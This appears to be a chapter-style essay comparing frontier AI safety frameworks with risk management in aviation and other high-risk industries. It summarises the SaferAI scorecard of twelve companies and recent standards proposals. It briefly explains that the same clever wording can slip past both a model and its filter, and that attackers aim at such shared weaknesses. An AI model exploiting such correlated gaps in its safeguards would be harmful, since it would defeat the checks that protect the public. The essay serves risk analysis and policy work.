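Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. The limit for each is therefore

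(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

Each term depends on something AI lacks. The first comes from a long record of accidents, and frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, a point Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues make about loss of control in particular. The second requires investigators to agree on what caused each accident. The third depends on engineers being able to list the ways an aircraft might fail, but a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses, and one risk may involve many scenarios that affect one another.

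The unit of measurement is also a problem. A flight hour means much the same thing on every aircraft, but an hour of running Heron might involve one student's homework or 1,000 agents working in a laboratory. The same danger could therefore look different depending on whether the rate is per hour, per question or per model.

Testing alone could not verify the aviation limit either. Showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a billion hours would take about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. Engineers instead combine systems that fail independently. If two such systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in ten billion.

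AI safeguards are much less likely than aircraft parts to fail independently. Suppose the model Heron wrongly answers one dangerous question in 1,000, and its filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the two failures were independent, a dangerous answer would get through once in a million attempts. But the same clever wording may get past both. If the filter misses half of the answers that such wording produces, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, which is 500 times as often. Attacks on AI safeguards, unlike cracks in a wing, are also deliberately aimed at these shared weaknesses.

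These difficulties explain why frameworks describe thresholds in words. ISO 31000 warns that numbers can mislead when people use them badly. A precise figure based on guesses could make a risky release look scientific. Some harms, such as discrimination, are also hard to express as a probability.

Risks can still be estimated without a record of past disasters. Nuclear engineers had few meltdowns to study, so they broke accidents down into steps and estimated the probability of each. Researchers have begun to do this for AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues cite an approach that others have applied to nine models of cybersecurity risk. It starts from how often attacks succeed without AI, then uses benchmarks and expert judgement to estimate how much AI changes each step.

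The result would be a range. If Heron's developer estimated the annual risk of an epidemic at between one in 10,000 and one in 200,000, it would know, even without the true figure, that the risk was above its limit of one in a million and that it had to add safeguards. If the range extended from one in 10,000 to one in ten million, the developer would learn that its evidence could not support a release decision.

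Some companies measure marginal risk, the amount a model adds to a chosen baseline, instead of setting an absolute limit. European transport regulators use a related principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. The frameworks' version is looser, because companies choose different baselines and some of these change over time. If each of ten successive models is 10% riskier than the one before, each increase looks small, but the tenth model is about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues warn that risk across the industry could build up this way without anyone noticing.

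### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI (December 2025, revised 2026), is the most detailed attempt to measure the gap. It scores each framework on 65 criteria drawn from older high-risk industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

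Two researchers gave each company an initial score from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The team published its reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so companies and critics can challenge individual judgements.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

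Several criteria cover the three mechanisms directly or come close:

| Criterion | Leading scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Stated frequency of evaluations | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven at 10% or less |
| Outside groups can repeat evaluations | Anthropic 50% | None above 25% |
| Outside evaluators can report without interference | None | All twelve at 0% |
| External audit | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% | None above 25% |
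| Escalation when something goes wrong | NVIDIA 75%; Anthropic, G42 and xAI 50% | Five at 10% or less |
| Safe ways for staff to speak up | Anthropic and G42 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75% | OpenAI 25%, the rest lower |
| Sharing information with peers and governments | Anthropic and G42 90%, Amazon 75% | Most at 25% or less |

The mechanisms that Ziosi and colleagues described as innovations of safety frameworks were weak or missing in many of those frameworks. Anthropic was the only company to tie evaluations to both a fixed interval and growth in compute. NVIDIA led on escalation because it promised regular safety drills, which are common in older industries but which few AI companies had adopted.

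The scores were uneven, which fits the history of these mechanisms. A company that copied the best provisions would have scored 75% on governance and 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but companies don't use them, while risk analysis may need methods that nobody has invented yet.

### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their method. They scored what the frameworks contain, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. They gave credit for having a process without judging its quality, so a company would earn the same points for using auditors with little expertise as for using excellent ones. Reasonable people could also disagree about whether a vague passage deserves 25% or 50%.

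As an example of the first problem, OpenAI scored only 10% for sharing information in the table above, although it had signed the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement in March 2025. Conversely, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

The overall ranking also depends on the weights. If the average left out governance, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%. This scorecard puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but others that cover research and model documentation rank Google DeepMind higher. Small differences in the totals therefore mean little, though the scores on individual criteria are still useful.

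Stelling and colleagues disclose a possible conflict of interest. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and G42 finished third, ahead of much larger developers. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that shares three authors with the study. This does not make the scores wrong, but G42's framework may have scored well partly because its advisers and examiners had the same idea of a good framework.

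The broadest objection is that it is unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of industries that have had decades to mature. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural and call their benchmark aspirational. The 54% ceiling answers the objection better because it counts only commitments that AI companies had already made. But a commitment is easier to make for a company that does not build the most capable models and may never have to act on it.

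### Changes since the assessment

Scorecards go out of date because companies revise their frameworks so quickly. xAI and Google DeepMind changed theirs while the study was under way, and both lost points. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to letting outside teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August, xAI had dropped the commitment to outside testing and stated only that it "may" notify the authorities.

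The second version of Google DeepMind's framework listed the evidence the company would use after release, including incidents of misuse and attempted misuse. The third refers only to "post-market monitoring". The company previously said it would update a safety case, but now says the case "may be updated if deemed necessary". These changes weakened the link between an incident and a new assessment, a link that ISO 14971 makes compulsory for medical device makers.

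Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. That version scored 100% for evaluation frequency because it had a compute trigger as well as a time limit. The current version has no compute figure, so it would presumably score lower. All twelve companies scored zero for letting outsiders report without interference, but METR can now publish its findings about Anthropic without a veto. Anthropic granted that right in a separate arrangement, so an assessment limited to frameworks might still not count it.

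The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. The law seems to have had a more consistent effect on the frameworks' length than on their strictness.

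### New standards for frontier AI

Standards bodies had started to respond by late 2026, but mostly with proposals. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced a US project to write a framework covering every stage of managing the risks specific to frontier AI. The project is the closest match to the recommendation by Ziosi and colleagues that future standards include protected reporting channels, clear triggers for deeper analysis, and defined roles for outside experts.

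ANSI, which coordinates standards in the United States, invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part in the project. The head of the Frontier Model Forum publicly supports it. The Forum's members know the most about how frameworks work in practice, but they would benefit from a standard they already meet. Participants from other high-risk industries could compare each proposal with the rules they follow.

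Singapore has concentrated on testing, and in April it proposed an international standard for benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Ler (2026), in *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing*, reported that experts from more than 35 national bodies would discuss the draft, ISO/IEC 42119-8. The standard is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. That would improve the tests developers run after an evaluation trigger, but it would not determine when they have to run them.

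China is leading a third effort. Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026) reported on 24 November that China and several other countries had drafted international guidance on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models. This appears to be the project listed in Genorma's standards catalogue as *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568*. The listed scope covers sources of risk, the people affected, and guidance on analysing and treating risks, but does not specifically mention triggers, external assessments or incident reports.

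If it is the same project, the ballot to start it opened on 30 October 2024, and the text was still a proposal 25 months later. Anthropic issued three new versions of its policy between March 2025 and February 2026. A standard that specified a benchmark or compute figure could be obsolete before it was published.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that following an ISO/IEC standard, including ISO/IEC 42001, does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the EU's AI Act, because the EU must first cite the standard in its Official Journal. Governments have so far moved faster than the standards bodies, since the EU Code of Practice already covers all three mechanisms.

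The slow process of setting standards is better suited to definitions of a near miss, levels of independence for assessors and a common format for incident reports. These should not need to change with every new model, and they are most useful when every company uses the same ones. Capability tests and the intervals between them need faster revision. A standard could require each developer to publish and justify its testing interval, and leave the length of that interval to a shorter document that experts update every few months.
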